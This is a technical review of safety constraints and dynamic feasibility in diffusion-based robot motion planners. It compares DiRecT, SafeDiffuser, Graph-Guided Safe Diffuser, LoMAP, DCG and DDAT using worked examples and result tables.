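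MD-COAS took about three to four times as long as the other two. On two-dimensional maps, it succeeded every time at the six easier levels, where obstacles covered up to 16% of the area. At the four hardest levels, where overlapping shapes form non-convex obstacles and cover up to 33%, its success rate fell to about 50%, still higher than the other planners' rates. The drop may be because a half-plane next to a non-convex obstacle can contain unsafe points.

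A variant that kept the projection settings fixed was about as safe as the full method but slower on the crowded maps. A variant with the augmented Lagrangian alone succeeded less often in tight spaces. In these tests the projection improved safety, while the schedule mainly saved computation.

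## Does a corrected sampler still draw from the distribution the planner learned?

A sampler can return only safe plans and still return the wrong ones, for instance by placing nearly all of them against an obstacle's edge. Let p(τ) be the distribution that the planner learned. If safety is the only new requirement, the ideal sampler draws from p restricted to the safe plans:

p(τ | safe) = p(τ) / P(safe) if τ satisfies every constraint, and 0 otherwise

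Here P(safe) is the probability that the uncorrected planner draws a safe plan. Unsafe plans now have probability zero, and any two safe plans keep their relative probabilities. Of all distributions that produce only safe plans, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, which equals −log P(safe).

### A plan with a single number

Suppose a plan is one number x, the planner draws it from a standard normal distribution, and the constraint is x ≥ 1. Correct samples follow that distribution restricted to x ≥ 1, so their density falls smoothly above 1 and their mean is 1.525. Projecting the finished samples instead moves the 84.1% that fall below 1 to exactly 1, which gives a mean of only 1.083.

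Rejection sampling, which draws until a sample satisfies the constraint, samples exactly from the learned distribution conditioned on that constraint. It keeps 15.9% of the draws, so each usable sample takes 6.3 draws on average.

Repeated projection can also sample the correct distribution. A Langevin sampler that takes tiny steps and returns to 1 whenever it crosses below will, if it runs long enough, visit the values above 1 in proportion to their normal density. This case favours Christopher and colleagues' method because the safe set is convex. Around the disc, the safe plans form two separate groups, and the share of plans taking each route depends on where the sampler started.

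### When safe plans are rare

In the example, rejection sampling takes 6.3 draws per usable plan at a threshold of 1, 741 at a threshold of 3, and 3.5 million at a threshold of 5.

Joint plans reach this range quickly as the number of robots grows, because every robot must avoid every other one. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) drew 128 unconstrained joint plans for each of 100 starting configurations in a map with a central block. With four robots, 16.2% of the plans were safe, and 54% of the configurations had at least one safe plan. With eight robots, these figures fell to 0.1% and 2%. With twelve, none of the 12,800 plans was safe.

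A tiny P(safe) also makes the target distribution itself less reliable. If a planner learned only straight paths across an open floor, its few plans that avoid a new disc-shaped obstacle are probably mistakes. Restricting the learned distribution to safe plans keeps those mistakes in their original relative proportions and gives no extra weight to sensible detours.

### Why early corrections do harm

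A noisy sample need not satisfy a constraint on the finished plan, as with the waypoint at (3, 0). In the one-number example at ᾱᵢ = 0.01, a noisy value of 1 leads to a safe result with probability 18%, slightly more than the 13% for a noisy value of −1. If one adds this much noise to safe samples, only about a fifth of the noisy values exceed 1. A sampler that projects noisy values onto x ≥ 1 would therefore move about four-fifths of the values that needed no correction.

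The right correction at each step is the one that guidance approximates. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, set out the general result for a planner that should favour plans with a high return R. To draw from p(τ) · exp(R(τ)), up to a constant, the sampler must follow the gradient of

log E[exp(R(τ₀)) | τᵢ]

where the expectation covers all finished plans τ₀ that the noisy trajectory τᵢ could lead to. For a hard constraint, replace exp(R) with 1 for safe plans and 0 for unsafe ones. The expression becomes log P(safe | τᵢ), and the sampler draws from the conditional target.

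In the one-number example, this probability is Φ((√ᾱᵢ · xᵢ − 1) / √(1 − ᾱᵢ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For real plans, designers usually train a network with a squared-error loss, so it learns the average return E[R(τ₀) | τᵢ] instead. This average is never larger than the correct quantity, and its gradient also differs. Lee and Choi prove that the error in the gradient can grow with the square root of the number of entries in the trajectory. They prove this only for some noisy trajectory, so a typical one may have a smaller error.

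### DiRecT: constrain only the finished plan

Giaretta and colleagues treat the sampler as a system to be controlled. A control u adds a push to each denoising step, and the task is to minimise

E[λJ(τ₀) + ½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt] subject to τ₀ satisfying every constraint

J is an optional cost, such as path length, with weight λ. The noisy trajectories are unconstrained. The second term equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled denoising processes, so the solution changes the learned process as little as possible. When J = 0, the exact solution draws from the conditional target, because the starting noise carries almost no information about the finished plan.

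Solving this problem exactly is out of reach, since every early push affects the result through the whole chain of network evaluations. DiRecT borrows from receding-horizon control and solves a small problem at each denoising step:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step to reach τ̄.
2. Compute the clean estimate τ̂₀ of τ̄.
3. Find the plan y that satisfies the constraints and minimises λJ(y) + w‖y − τ̂₀‖², where the weight w depends on the noise level.
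4. Shift the noisy trajectory by the same correction, scaled to the noise level: τᵢ₋₁ = τ̄ + √ᾱᵢ₋₁ · (y − τ̂₀).

The last step returns y, so the finished plan satisfies the constraints whenever the last solve succeeds. A single projection at the end gives the same guarantee. Without a cost J, the third step is a projection of the clean estimate. Unlike Predict-Project-Renoise, DiRecT needs no backward pass through the network and keeps the noise already in the trajectory instead of drawing new noise.

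The one-number example shows how much error the approximations introduce. During denoising, the clean estimate of x moves like a Brownian motion that starts at 0 and reaches a variance of 1. DiRecT pushes the estimate back up whenever it falls below 1. With many small steps and corrections from the start, the result is 1 + |z| for a standard normal z, which has a mean of 1.80 instead of the correct 1.525. The samples end up too far inside the safe set because DiRecT keeps the estimate above 1 throughout denoising, although only the final value has to be. If the corrections begin only at ᾱ = 0.5, the mean is 1.57. In the maze tests, DiRecT corrects only the second half of its 32 denoising steps, which starts near that noise level. The close match to 1.525 is partly luck, since the same rule gives a mean of 2.56 for the constraint x ≥ 2, where the correct value is 2.37.

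### DiRecT's results

The maze tests used two obstacle layouts, one broad and one narrow, with 100 runs each. A run counted as safe if the robot touched no obstacle during execution. Giaretta and colleagues also gave every planner except plain Diffuser a linear model of the robot's dynamics, either as a constraint or as a penalty.

| Planner | Safe runs, broad | Score | Seconds | Safe runs, narrow | Score | Seconds |
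|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Guidance on the clean estimate | 4% | 1.59 | 3.6 | 0% | 1.62 | 3.6 |
| Projected Diffusion | 22% | 1.12 | 46 | 78% | 0.16 | 113 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 8% | −0.01 | 5.7 | 0% | 0.16 | 6.0 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 4% | 1.19 | 149 | 0% | 0.74 | 510 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 52% | 0.91 | 487 | 37% | 1.16 | 1,424 |
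| DiRecT | 97% | 1.50 | 18 | 94% | 1.62 | 98 |

DiRecT's robot spent an average of 0.45 time steps inside obstacles in the broad layout and 0.23 in the narrow one, compared with 46 and 104 for Diffuser. Projected Diffusion reached 78% in the narrow layout but had a score of 0.16, which suggests that the robot seldom reached its goal.

The comparison with Projected Diffusion is the most informative. Both planners took 32 denoising steps, applied corrections during the second half of those steps and used the same solver. The main difference is that Projected Diffusion projected the noisy trajectory and DiRecT projected the clean estimate, although DiRecT could also minimise path length. In the broad layout, every Projected Diffusion plan avoided the added obstacles, but Giaretta and colleagues attribute its poor runs to plans that left the learned maze structure and cut through walls. The other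 comparisons are weaker because the team had to adapt the competing methods to a dynamics constraint, and some became unstable.

In a second test, a robot arm replanned every four steps while avoiding pillars and satisfying some constraints added after training. DiRecT was safe and reached the target in all 100 runs, taking 0.69 seconds per plan. Projected Diffusion was safe in 77% of runs and took 1.37 seconds per plan. Guidance was safe in 88% and took 6.6 seconds.

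The multi-robot tests compared DiRecT with a planner that sampled freely and then applied DiRecT's optimiser once at the end. With twenty robots around the central block and the strictest speed limit, 95.2% of DiRecT's joint plans were safe, but almost none of the other planner's were. With a medium limit, 100% of DiRecT's plans and 49.9% of the other planner's were safe, but DiRecT took 127 seconds and the other planner took 10.

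These tests also measured how well plans kept to the motion pattern in the demonstrations, such as driving counterclockwise around the block. DiRecT usually matched the unconstrained planner, but its adherence was lower on a map with two narrow one-way corridors. Giaretta and colleagues attribute this to the comparison with methods whose plans were mostly infeasible, but that doesn't explain the result with four robots and a medium speed limit, where 94.3% of the single projection's plans were safe, with an adherence of 0.953, compared with 96.9% and 0.937 for DiRecT.

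### Leaving the region that the data support

In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) use the term "manifold rupture" for the failure in which safety corrections push a sample away from the region around the demonstrations faster than the network can pull it back. The resulting plan may satisfy the safety constraints but be impossible for the robot to follow. (This is a different Yang from the one behind SafeFlowMatcher.)

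Their theorem states a sufficient condition. Let d be the sample's distance from that region, f the part of the safety push that points directly away from it, and c an upper limit on the network's pull. The expected squared distance grows in the next small step if

d · (f − c) > R/2

where R bounds the effect of the random noise. In a maze test, the safety push exceeded the network's pull at some point in all 100 episodes, with a median ratio of 78.7 while the constraint was active. That measurement used the whole push instead of its outward part, so it does not verify the condition. The theorem also measures how far a noisy sample is from the region of finished plans, although noisy samples are supposed to be far from it, and it covers one step, after which the network may still bring the sample back.

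The execution results are better evidence. The maze had one circular obstacle added near a narrow corner, and the starts and goals were random. A run counted as a success if it reached the goal without a collision.

| Planner | Success | Hit a wall | Entered the obstacle | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 52% | 26% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Classifier guidance | 52% | 26% | 21% | 0.73 |
| Truncation | 37% | 30% | 33% | 2.02 |
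| SafeDiffuser, robust | 36% | 40% | 23% | 40.69 |
| Hierarchical diffusion | 46% | 19% | 32% | 1.02 |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.99 |

SafeDiffuser succeeded less often than the uncorrected planner, mainly because wall collisions rose from 26% to 40%. The planner had learned from the demonstrations where the walls were, but the correction accounted only for the new obstacle and undid some of that learning. Classifier guidance performed exactly like Diffuser, so the guidance was probably too weak to have an effect. Yang and colleagues reran all the competing methods themselves.

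### Searching a graph before sampling

Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser moves the safety decision out of the denoising process. Before deployment, a neural network sorts the demonstrated states into a limited number of groups, each of which becomes a node in a graph. An edge joins two nodes if some demonstration went from one to the other in a fixed number of time steps, 32 in the maze. Each edge has a cost:

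cost = λ₁ · distance − λ₂ · log P(next node | current node)

The second term penalizes rare transitions. At planning time, the method deletes every node whose representative state is unsafe and finds the remaining route with the lowest total weight. A diffusion planner then generates a short trajectory segment between each pair of neighbouring nodes on that route, with both ends fixed and no safety correction.

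Yang and colleagues bound the probability that any piece strays too far. For M pieces covering a horizon H, a margin δ and random deviations of scale σ, it is at most

2M · exp(−2Mδ² / (σ²H))

If 2δ²/(σ²H) is 0.5, four pieces give a useless bound above 1, but ten give 0.13 and twenty give 0.002. The bound assumes that the pieces are independent and that each deviates like a Brownian motion pinned at both ends. Measurements in the maze roughly support both assumptions. However, the method deletes nodes without checking the paths between the nodes that remain, so a demonstrated path between two safe nodes may cross a new obstacle.

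Both the graph costs and the diffusion pieces improved performance. Without the penalty on rare transitions, success in the maze fell from 98% to 80%. For the simulated walker and hopper, Yang and colleagues replaced the diffusion pieces with straight lines or smooth curves between the same kinds of states. The plans stayed below the roof, but the walker's score dropped from 0.496 to at most 0.024, and the hopper's from 0.446 to at most 0.057.

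The method stays near the demonstrations, but it does not sample from the conditional target distribution. It always takes the lowest-cost route, even if the demonstrations split evenly between two safe ones. Yang and colleagues list this loss of variety as a limitation and suggest random graph search to address it. They also expect trouble with manipulation tasks, where similar arm positions can allow very different next moves depending on what the arm is holding.

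### Pulling guided samples back towards the demonstrations

LoMAP, the method of Lee and Choi, keeps guidance and repairs the sample after each guided step. It estimates the clean trajectory, retrieves the demonstrations most similar to that estimate, and adds noise to them to match the current noise level. It then finds the few directions that explain 99% of their variation and projects the noisy sample onto the subspace they span, which roughly represents the data rather than the constraints.

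In maze tests with random starts and goals, LoMAP produced fewer plans that passed through walls than Diffuser or Restoration Gap Guidance, an earlier method that refines samples with a detector for unusual plans. LoMAP also kept more variety in its routes than Restoration Gap Guidance did. In the large maze with a fixed goal, LoMAP raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 151.9. On four tasks in which a simulated ant crosses a maze, it raised a hierarchical planner's average score from 55.3 to 86.7.

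All of these tests used guidance towards a goal or a high return in familiar mazes. A new obstacle is harder because the nearest demonstrations may run straight through it. For the point robot trained on straight runs, the subspace contains little besides straight runs once the noise is low, so the repair would undo a detour around the disc. The subspace also includes averages of the trajectories in it, so it can contain a route through the middle of the disc, as an early clean estimate can.

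Related methods in image generation project the guidance gradient onto the data region, limit each guided step to a sphere, or use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data. Lee and Choi consider the autoencoder method hard to transfer to planning, where a suitable pretrained autoencoder is often unavailable.

### What likelihood, reward and diversity measure

None of the usual scores directly tests whether a sampler draws from the conditional target. Likelihood under the learned model can even be higher for a wrong sampler than for a correct one. In the one-number example, the average log-density is −2.18 for correct samples, −1.54 for projected samples, and −1.42 for a sampler that always returns 1, which is the highest value a safe sampler can reach. A high likelihood shows that individual plans look typical, but not that they occur in the right proportions.

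Reward doesn't separate the methods either. In DiRecT's narrow maze, guidance scored 1.619 with no safe runs, while DiRecT scored 1.624 with 94% safe runs. Smoothness also fails to separate them. In the broad maze, plans from Projected Diffusion and DiRecT had the same average acceleration to three decimal places, but 22% of Projected Diffusion's runs were safe, compared with 97% of DiRecT's.

A corrected sampler can also depart from the learned distribution by producing more diverse trajectories than the original planner. Giaretta and colleagues generated pairs of trajectories for two agents that each push a block, with a speed limit as the constraint and an extra objective term that rewarded different paths. The distance between paired trajectories increased, as intended, from 3.26 for the original planner to between 4.05 and 4.23 for DiRecT.

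Where safe plans are common, rejection sampling can directly test whether a corrected sampler draws from the planner's learned distribution conditioned on safety. With four robots on an empty map, 61.7% of the unconstrained joint plans were already safe. Discarding the unsafe plans leaves true samples from that conditional distribution, and their routes, clearances and speeds could be compared with those of the corrected sampler's plans.

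## Why can a plan that satisfies every constraint be impossible to follow?

A robot can follow a plan only if its dynamics allow the move from each waypoint to the next. Safety constraints apply to single waypoints, so a correction that adjusts each waypoint separately can make every state safe and still leave moves that the robot cannot make.

### The point robot's corrected plan

The straight plan at y = 0.1 has ten waypoints inside the disc. Projection moves each one to the nearest point on the edge. The table covers the left half and the first waypoint of the right half, which mirrors the left.

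| Waypoint | Moves to | Distance from the waypoint before it |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0.1) | (−0.994, 0.110) | 0.11 |
| (−0.7, 0.1) | (−0.990, 0.141) | 0.03 |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | (−0.981, 0.196) | 0.06 |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.949, 0.316) | 0.12 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | 0.46 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 |

All 16 waypoints now satisfy b ≥ 0, but the robot can travel only 0.25 per time step. Three moves exceed that limit: the jump of 1.414 in the middle and the moves of 0.46 on either side of it. The straight path of the jump also passes through the disc.

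The jump is a local trap by Xiao and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues note in *SafeFlowMatcher* that users must choose the distance threshold in this definition themselves. For the point robot, the natural threshold is 0.25. No single threshold suits a robot with momentum, because the positions it can reach next depend on its current velocity.

Suppose that at each time step a controller moves the robot up to 0.25 towards the waypoint scheduled for that step. The robot enters the disc when the plan first calls for a move of 0.46, stays inside for eight consecutive time steps and finishes 0.37 from its goal. It would have spent ten time steps inside if it had followed the uncorrected plan, so the correction removed every violation from the plan but only a fifth of the violations from the robot's actual motion.

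A safe plan within the limit does exist. The shortest route over the top has two straight pieces of length 1.12 and an arc of length 1.32, for a total of about 3.57, and fifteen moves can cover 3.75. If the route follows a circle of radius 1.01 instead of the disc's edge, the lines between waypoints also stay outside the disc, and the total rises only to 3.58.

If the robot takes the shortest route in equal moves, the two middle waypoints end up 0.89 from their original places, only slightly further than the 0.86 that projection moves them. The gap is larger at other waypoints. The one at (−0.9, 0.1) has to move 0.44, while projection moves it only 0.09. The one at (−1.1, 0.1) was already safe, but it has to move 0.29 because the robot must start climbing early. A method that moves only the ten unsafe waypoints and leaves the six safe ones in place cannot repair this plan, because the shortest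 path around the disc from (−1.1, 0.1) to (1.1, 0.1) is about 3.02 long and the eleven moves available can cover only 2.75.

### Why random samples miss the feasible plans

The point robot can change both numbers in its state directly, so its reachable set is a full disc and a small error in a waypoint usually does no harm. Most robots can't change their whole state directly. Bouvier and colleagues describe the state of the simulated one-legged Hopper with 12 numbers and its action with 3. Each action leads to one next state, so the reachable set has at most 3 dimensions in a 12-dimensional space, and a planned next state must satisfy at least 9 equations exactly to be reachable.

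| System | State numbers | Actions | Equations per time step, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hopper | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Walker | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Quadcopter | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Unitree GO1 and GO2 (four-legged robots) | 37 | 12 | 25 |

If a sampler's errors spread over all 12 of Hopper's dimensions, it lands exactly on the reachable set with probability zero. If states within a small tolerance of the set also count, the probability is positive, but halving the tolerance divides it by about 2⁹ = 512, and the plan has to fall within the tolerance at every time step. A trained network does much better than random errors would, but its training doesn't force the nine error components that point off the reachable set to be exactly zero.

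The number of equations a plan must satisfy depends on what the plan contains. A double integrator is a point mass whose actions are accelerations. In the plane it has four state numbers (position and velocity) and two actions, so its reachable set is also thin. But it is fully actuated, meaning each way of moving has its own actuator. If its plan lists only positions, some accelerations will produce them, and those accelerations only have to stay within the limit. Hopper has six ways of moving (forwards, upwards, tilting and three joints) but only three motors, so its plan must still satisfy some equations even if it leaves out velocities.

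### What one shifted waypoint does to the rest

The double integrator also shows what a separate correction ignores. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, its dynamics are

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 · v(k)
v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 · u(k)

where p is position, v velocity and u acceleration. Suppose an obstacle correction shifts a single position by 0.1 metres and leaves everything else alone. The equations before and after that position no longer hold. To keep the shift without moving any other position, the velocity before it has to rise by 1 metre per second and the one after it has to fall by 1. The three accelerations involved then change by +10, −20 and +10 metres per second squared. A ten-centimetre bump needs about twice the acceleration of gravity.

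Spreading the bump over ten times as many time steps would reduce these accelerations by a factor of about 100, but it would also move waypoints that are not near the obstacle. DDAT and SAD-Flower account for this coupling between waypoints by including the dynamics in the correction.

### Measuring infeasibility

For a plan that contains both states and actions, the simplest measure is the residual of the dynamics equation:

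r(k) = ‖s(k+1) − f(s(k), a(k))‖

A plan without actions calls for the distance from each planned state to the reachable set of the state before it:

e(k) = min over a in A of ‖s(k+1) − f(s(k), a)‖

Bouvier and colleagues call e(k) the statewise admissibility error. For the point robot, it is the amount by which a move exceeds 0.25, so the corrected plan scores 0.21, 1.16 and 0.21 on its three long moves and zero on the rest. For a plain diffusion model of Hopper's states, the error was 0.11. They find the best action by numerical search, which had an error of only 0.00007 on real Hopper trajectories, so imprecise measurement does not explain the 0.11. That figure is hard to interpret because the norm combines lengths, angles and speeds. An error of 0.11 in the torso's height could end a run, while the same error in one joint's speed might not matter.

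A rollout measures the consequences more directly. An open-loop rollout executes the planned actions from the initial state without feedback and records how far the states drift from the plan. For plans without actions, Bouvier and colleagues start each time step from the state the robot has actually reached and choose the action that brings it closest to the next planned state. The controller that took the point robot through the disc chose its actions the same way. The cumulative admissibility error is the norm of all the resulting deviations. It is 2.50 for the corrected plan around the disc and 1.7 for Hopper's plans.

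A plan with a small residual can still be far from its rollout. Suppose that at each of 40 consecutive time steps, the double integrator's planned velocity is 0.01 higher than the previous velocity and acceleration imply. The residuals have a combined norm of 0.06, but the rollout ends 0.78 away from the plan because the errors accumulate in the velocity and then again in the position.

A simulated rollout can also check a plan before execution. In the 2023 version of SafeDiffuser, Xiao and colleagues say they use simulation to check that the robot can safely execute the computed path, but the algorithm they list doesn't include this step.

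### The restoration gap

All of these measures need a dynamics model or a simulator. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, proposed one that needs only the diffusion model:

1. Add Gaussian noise of scale σ to a finished plan τ.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the original plan, and average it over several noise draws.

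In symbols, the restoration gap is E‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖. The model was trained on feasible motion, so it should restore a feasible plan closely and turn an infeasible one into a different plan. A plan counts as infeasible if its gap exceeds a threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested this in the large Maze2D layout, where they labelled Diffuser's plans infeasible if the plans passed through walls. The infeasible plans had larger gaps than the others, and plans with larger gaps also earned lower scores. The team then trained a network to predict the gap and used its gradient as guidance. In the large maze, this raised Diffuser's score from 123.5 to 135.4, and to 143.9 with a regulariser that kept the guidance from exploiting the predictor's errors. Scores in the smaller mazes changed little. Two of the researchers, Lee and Choi, later wrote that the method relies on finely tuned guidance steps.

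A theorem bounds the rate of wrong classifications, but it assumes that the model already separates feasible from infeasible plans by a wide margin. The gradient of the model's log-probability must have a norm of at most C for every feasible plan and at least C + Δ for every infeasible one. For a plan of d numbers, Δ must be at least 4√d/σ.

The gap measures how unusual a plan is, so it reliably indicates infeasibility only if every unusual plan is infeasible. A safety correction can produce a plan that is unusual but feasible. For the point robot trained only on straight runs, a safe detour around the disc would have a larger gap than the straight plan through it.

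### Good plans that fail when executed

*Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Constrained Diffusers group) measured how much infeasibility ordinary guidance causes. A double integrator had to follow three reference curves: a heart, a sine wave and a harder looping curve. Each plan contained positions, velocities and accelerations for 40 to 80 time steps of 0.1 seconds. The cost was the squared distance to the curve plus a small penalty on large values. The clean estimate came from an exact formula instead of a trained network, so network errors cannot explain the results.

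They compared two deterministic samplers. With r for the ratio of the next noise level to the current one, ordinary guidance applies the gradient of the cost J after denoising:

τᵢ₋₁ = r · τᵢ + (1 − r) · τ̂₀(τᵢ) − η∇J(τᵢ)

Their own method, Denoising-Corrected Gradient guidance (DCG), applies it before:

τᵢ₋₁ = r · τᵢ + (1 − r) · τ̂₀(τᵢ − η∇J(τᵢ))

Under ordinary guidance, the planned positions followed the curves closely, but the rollouts of the planned accelerations strayed far from them. The combined residual of the dynamics and boundary conditions stayed large throughout denoising. Under DCG, the residual fell almost to zero and the rollouts nearly matched the plans, but tracking was slightly worse.

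The cost gradient acts almost entirely on the positions, so they no longer match the velocities and accelerations, as also happens with an obstacle correction. Because the dynamics are linear, the feasible plans form a flat subspace, and in this experiment the clean estimate always lies in it. DCG therefore adds nothing infeasible, and the infeasible part of τ shrinks by the factor r at every step. The noise level falls from 1 to 10⁻⁶ over the 1,000 steps, so a millionth of the infeasible part remains. Ordinary guidance adds a new infeasible part at every step, including the last, while denoising removes only about 1.4% of the accumulated infeasible part per step.

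A second experiment used a trained network and a unicycle, a wheeled robot that can drive forwards and turn but cannot move sideways. Each plan has 64 time steps, with four state values and two action values per step. Once the start is fixed, the 128 action values determine the remaining 252 state values, so the feasible plans form a thin curved surface. The table gives averages over 100 plans for each reference path. Rollout error is the sum of squared distances between planned and executed states.

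| Reference | Method | Planned cost | Executed cost | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | No guidance | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| Circle | Ordinary guidance | 0.02 | 1.17 | 1.65 |
| Circle | DCG | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Random path 1 | No guidance | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Random path 1 | Ordinary guidance | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Random path 1 | DCG | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Random path 2 | No guidance | 6.54 | 6.36 | 0.21 |
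| Random path 2 | Ordinary guidance | 0.05 | 3.88 | 2.87 |
| Random path 2 | DCG | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

With ordinary guidance, the executed cost was 59 to 79 times the planned cost. On the circle, guidance improved the plan's cost by almost 99% but the executed cost by only 21%. DCG kept most of its improvement during execution, though its rollout errors were still 1.5 to 2.8 times those of unguided plans. An earlier method that also uses the denoiser as an approximate projection had an executed cost of 0.18 on the circle, slightly better than DCG.

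Neither experiment included an obstacle, so both concern infeasibility rather than collisions. DCG also relies on the denoiser to distinguish feasible motions from infeasible ones, and its theory assumes that the training data accurately represent the feasible set.

### When infeasibility does no harm

Infeasible plans have caused little trouble on some systems. Bouvier and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly deployed diffusion planners on fully actuated systems such as Maze2D and robot arms. On these systems, a low-level controller can usually bring the robot close to the next position, and frequent replanning discards the rest of the plan before the robot reaches it.

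The point robot benefits in the same way. Suppose it replans after every move. Each new plan heads straight for the goal in steps of 0.2, and the same projection corrects the plan. The robot executes only the first move of each plan, so it never attempts the jump. It reaches the disc, slides slowly up the edge, passes over the top and arrives after 29 moves, with every state safe. The faulty correction slows the robot down, since the shortest route takes 15 moves. If the start and the goal had been exactly in line with the disc's centre, the robot would have stopped permanently at the edge.

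This works because the point robot can stop or turn at any moment. A cart that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If its plan turns back half a metre before a wall, the cart will hit the wall however often it replans. Hopper has even less control in mid-air, where its motors cannot change the path of its centre of mass.

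## How can the dynamics be enforced together with the safety constraints?

A planner that generates only actions always obeys its dynamics model, but obstacle constraints become more complicated. Planners that generate states must enforce the dynamics another way. DDAT moves each state into the set reachable from the previous state. SAD-Flower combines obstacles, action limits and dynamics in one optimisation problem, which it solves repeatedly during sampling.

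### Planning only the actions

Small errors in early actions can have large effects. If one acceleration of a double integrator is wrong by 1 metre per second squared for 0.1 seconds, the velocity is wrong by 0.1 metres per second from then on. After five seconds the position is wrong by half a metre.

The evidence that action sequences are harder to learn is mixed. Bouvier and colleagues trained diffusion models that generated only actions from a known starting state, then executed those actions without feedback. On Hopper, the survival rate was 25% with the action-only model and 50% with a model that generated states and actions together. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the action-only model did better, with 99% against 87%. It also earned the highest reward of four models on the Unitree GO1 quadruped, but the lowest on the very similar GO2. An action usually contains fewer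 numbers than a state, which should make it easier to predict.

Reaching an exact goal is harder when a planner generates only actions, because the final position depends on every action. In *PAD-TRO*, Chen and Paternain (2025) tested several planners on a simulated quadrotor. Model-Based Diffusion, which samples only actions, produced feasible flights that ended 0.60 metres from the goal on average. DRAX, which also samples states, ended 0.15 metres away, but its plans violated the dynamics. Huang and colleagues report a similar pattern for CoBL-Diffusion, which also generates only actions. In a large maze, it had no measurable dynamics error but scored only 0.15, compared with 1.42 for SAD-Flower.

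### DDAT: moving each state into reach

Bouvier and colleagues treat the dynamics as a black box. A simulator returns the next state for any state and action, but it provides neither equations nor gradients. DDAT uses it to correct a planned sequence of states in order:

1. Start from the robot's true initial state s(0).
2. Simulate one time step from s(k) under each extreme action, meaning every combination of the smallest and largest commands.
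3. Form the convex hull of the resulting states, which contains all their weighted averages.
4. Replace the planned next state with the nearest point in the hull, and call it s(k+1).
5. Repeat from the new state until the end of the plan.

With v₁ to v_q for the extreme actions, the hull is

C(s) = {Σⱼ λⱼ · f(s, vⱼ) : λⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ λⱼ = 1}

Hopper has three motors and therefore 2³ = 8 extreme actions. A quadruped with twelve motors has 4,096, so this version is impractical for it.

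If the reachable set is convex, the hull lies inside it and every corrected state is reachable. Convexity is a reasonable approximation for smooth dynamics and short time steps, but contact with the ground can make the set non-convex. If one extreme action lifts a foot and another keeps it planted, the average of the two outcomes may be a state that no action produces.

### Why correcting one step at a time can go wrong

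The procedure is greedy. It picks the best next state without considering where that state leads.

Suppose a cart on a rail follows p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 · v(k), and its motor changes only the velocity. The planned positions are correct, but every planned velocity after the start is 0.1 metres per second too high. The current state fixes the next position, so the projection can adjust only the next velocity, which it leaves at the planned value. The position error grows by a centimetre per time step and reaches about half a metre after 50 steps. The combined deviation from the plan is 2.01, whereas a feasible trajectory with the correct positions and slightly lower velocities would deviate by only 0.71.

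Bouvier and colleagues observed this on Hopper, where the diffusion model generated a height curve that almost matched a real trajectory, but the projected curve diverged from both. Choosing all the states together would avoid the problem, but they rejected this because it required too much computation.

Their first remedy adds a reference trajectory. The projection now chooses the point c in the hull that minimises

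‖s̃ − c‖ + λ · ‖s_ref − c‖

where s̃ is the planned next state and s_ref the reference state. During training the reference is the original demonstration. No demonstration is available when the planner generates a new plan, so the algorithm uses the sample before projection as its own reference. Taken literally, this makes the two distances identical and the reference has no effect. Hopper models with the reference did fall later than those with the plain projection, but they also followed a schedule for when to project, which the others did not.

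The walker and HalfCheetah needed more precision. For them the model also predicts actions, and DDAT builds a smaller hull from actions close to the predicted one. Another version drops the hull and simulates

s(k+1) = f(s(k), ã(k) + δa(k))

where ã is the predicted action and a small network computes the correction δa from the gap between the resulting state and the planned one. The simulator produces every state directly, so the plan is feasible as long as the corrected action stays within its limits. This version also works on the quadrupeds, because it doesn't need to simulate thousands of extreme actions.

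### When to project, and whether to train with it

DDAT does not project very noisy samples. As the noise falls from 0.2 to 0.0021, the probability of projecting each transition rises from zero to one. Projecting only some transitions interrupts the build-up of errors, because the next projection can start from an unprojected state.

With only five denoising steps, however, the schedule is nearly the same as a single projection at the end. The noise levels are about 80, 17.5, 2.5, 0.17 and 0.002, so the sampler projects none of the transitions in the first three steps, about 15% in the fourth and all of them in the last. This may explain why the two methods performed alike. The reward on Hopper was 364 with the schedule and 345 with a single final projection.

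Projecting from the beginning did much worse, with a reward of 131. In a slalom for a simulated quadcopter, none of its plans got past the obstacles, compared with 81% for the schedule and 79% for the final projection.

Bouvier and colleagues also projected the model's predictions during training, expecting the network to learn to compensate. This did not significantly change feasibility or survival, and it increased the training loss.

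### DDAT on simulated and real robots

The simulated robots executed plans of 200 or 300 time steps without replanning. The table shows how often they survived, which for the walking robots required not falling.

| What the model generates, and the correction | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions, none | 50% | 58% | 87% | 65% |
| States and actions, small hull | 67% | 84% | 94% | 66% |
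| States and actions, corrected action | 72% | 86% | 100% | 87% |
| States and actions, predicted action only | 13% | 82% | 97% | 76% |
| States, reference projection | 88% | 63% | not tested | 89% |
| Actions | 25% | 71% | 99% | 78% |

The corrected action helped on every robot. However, feasible plans can still fail. Simulating the predicted actions always gives a feasible plan, but Hopper survived only 13% of the time with this method.

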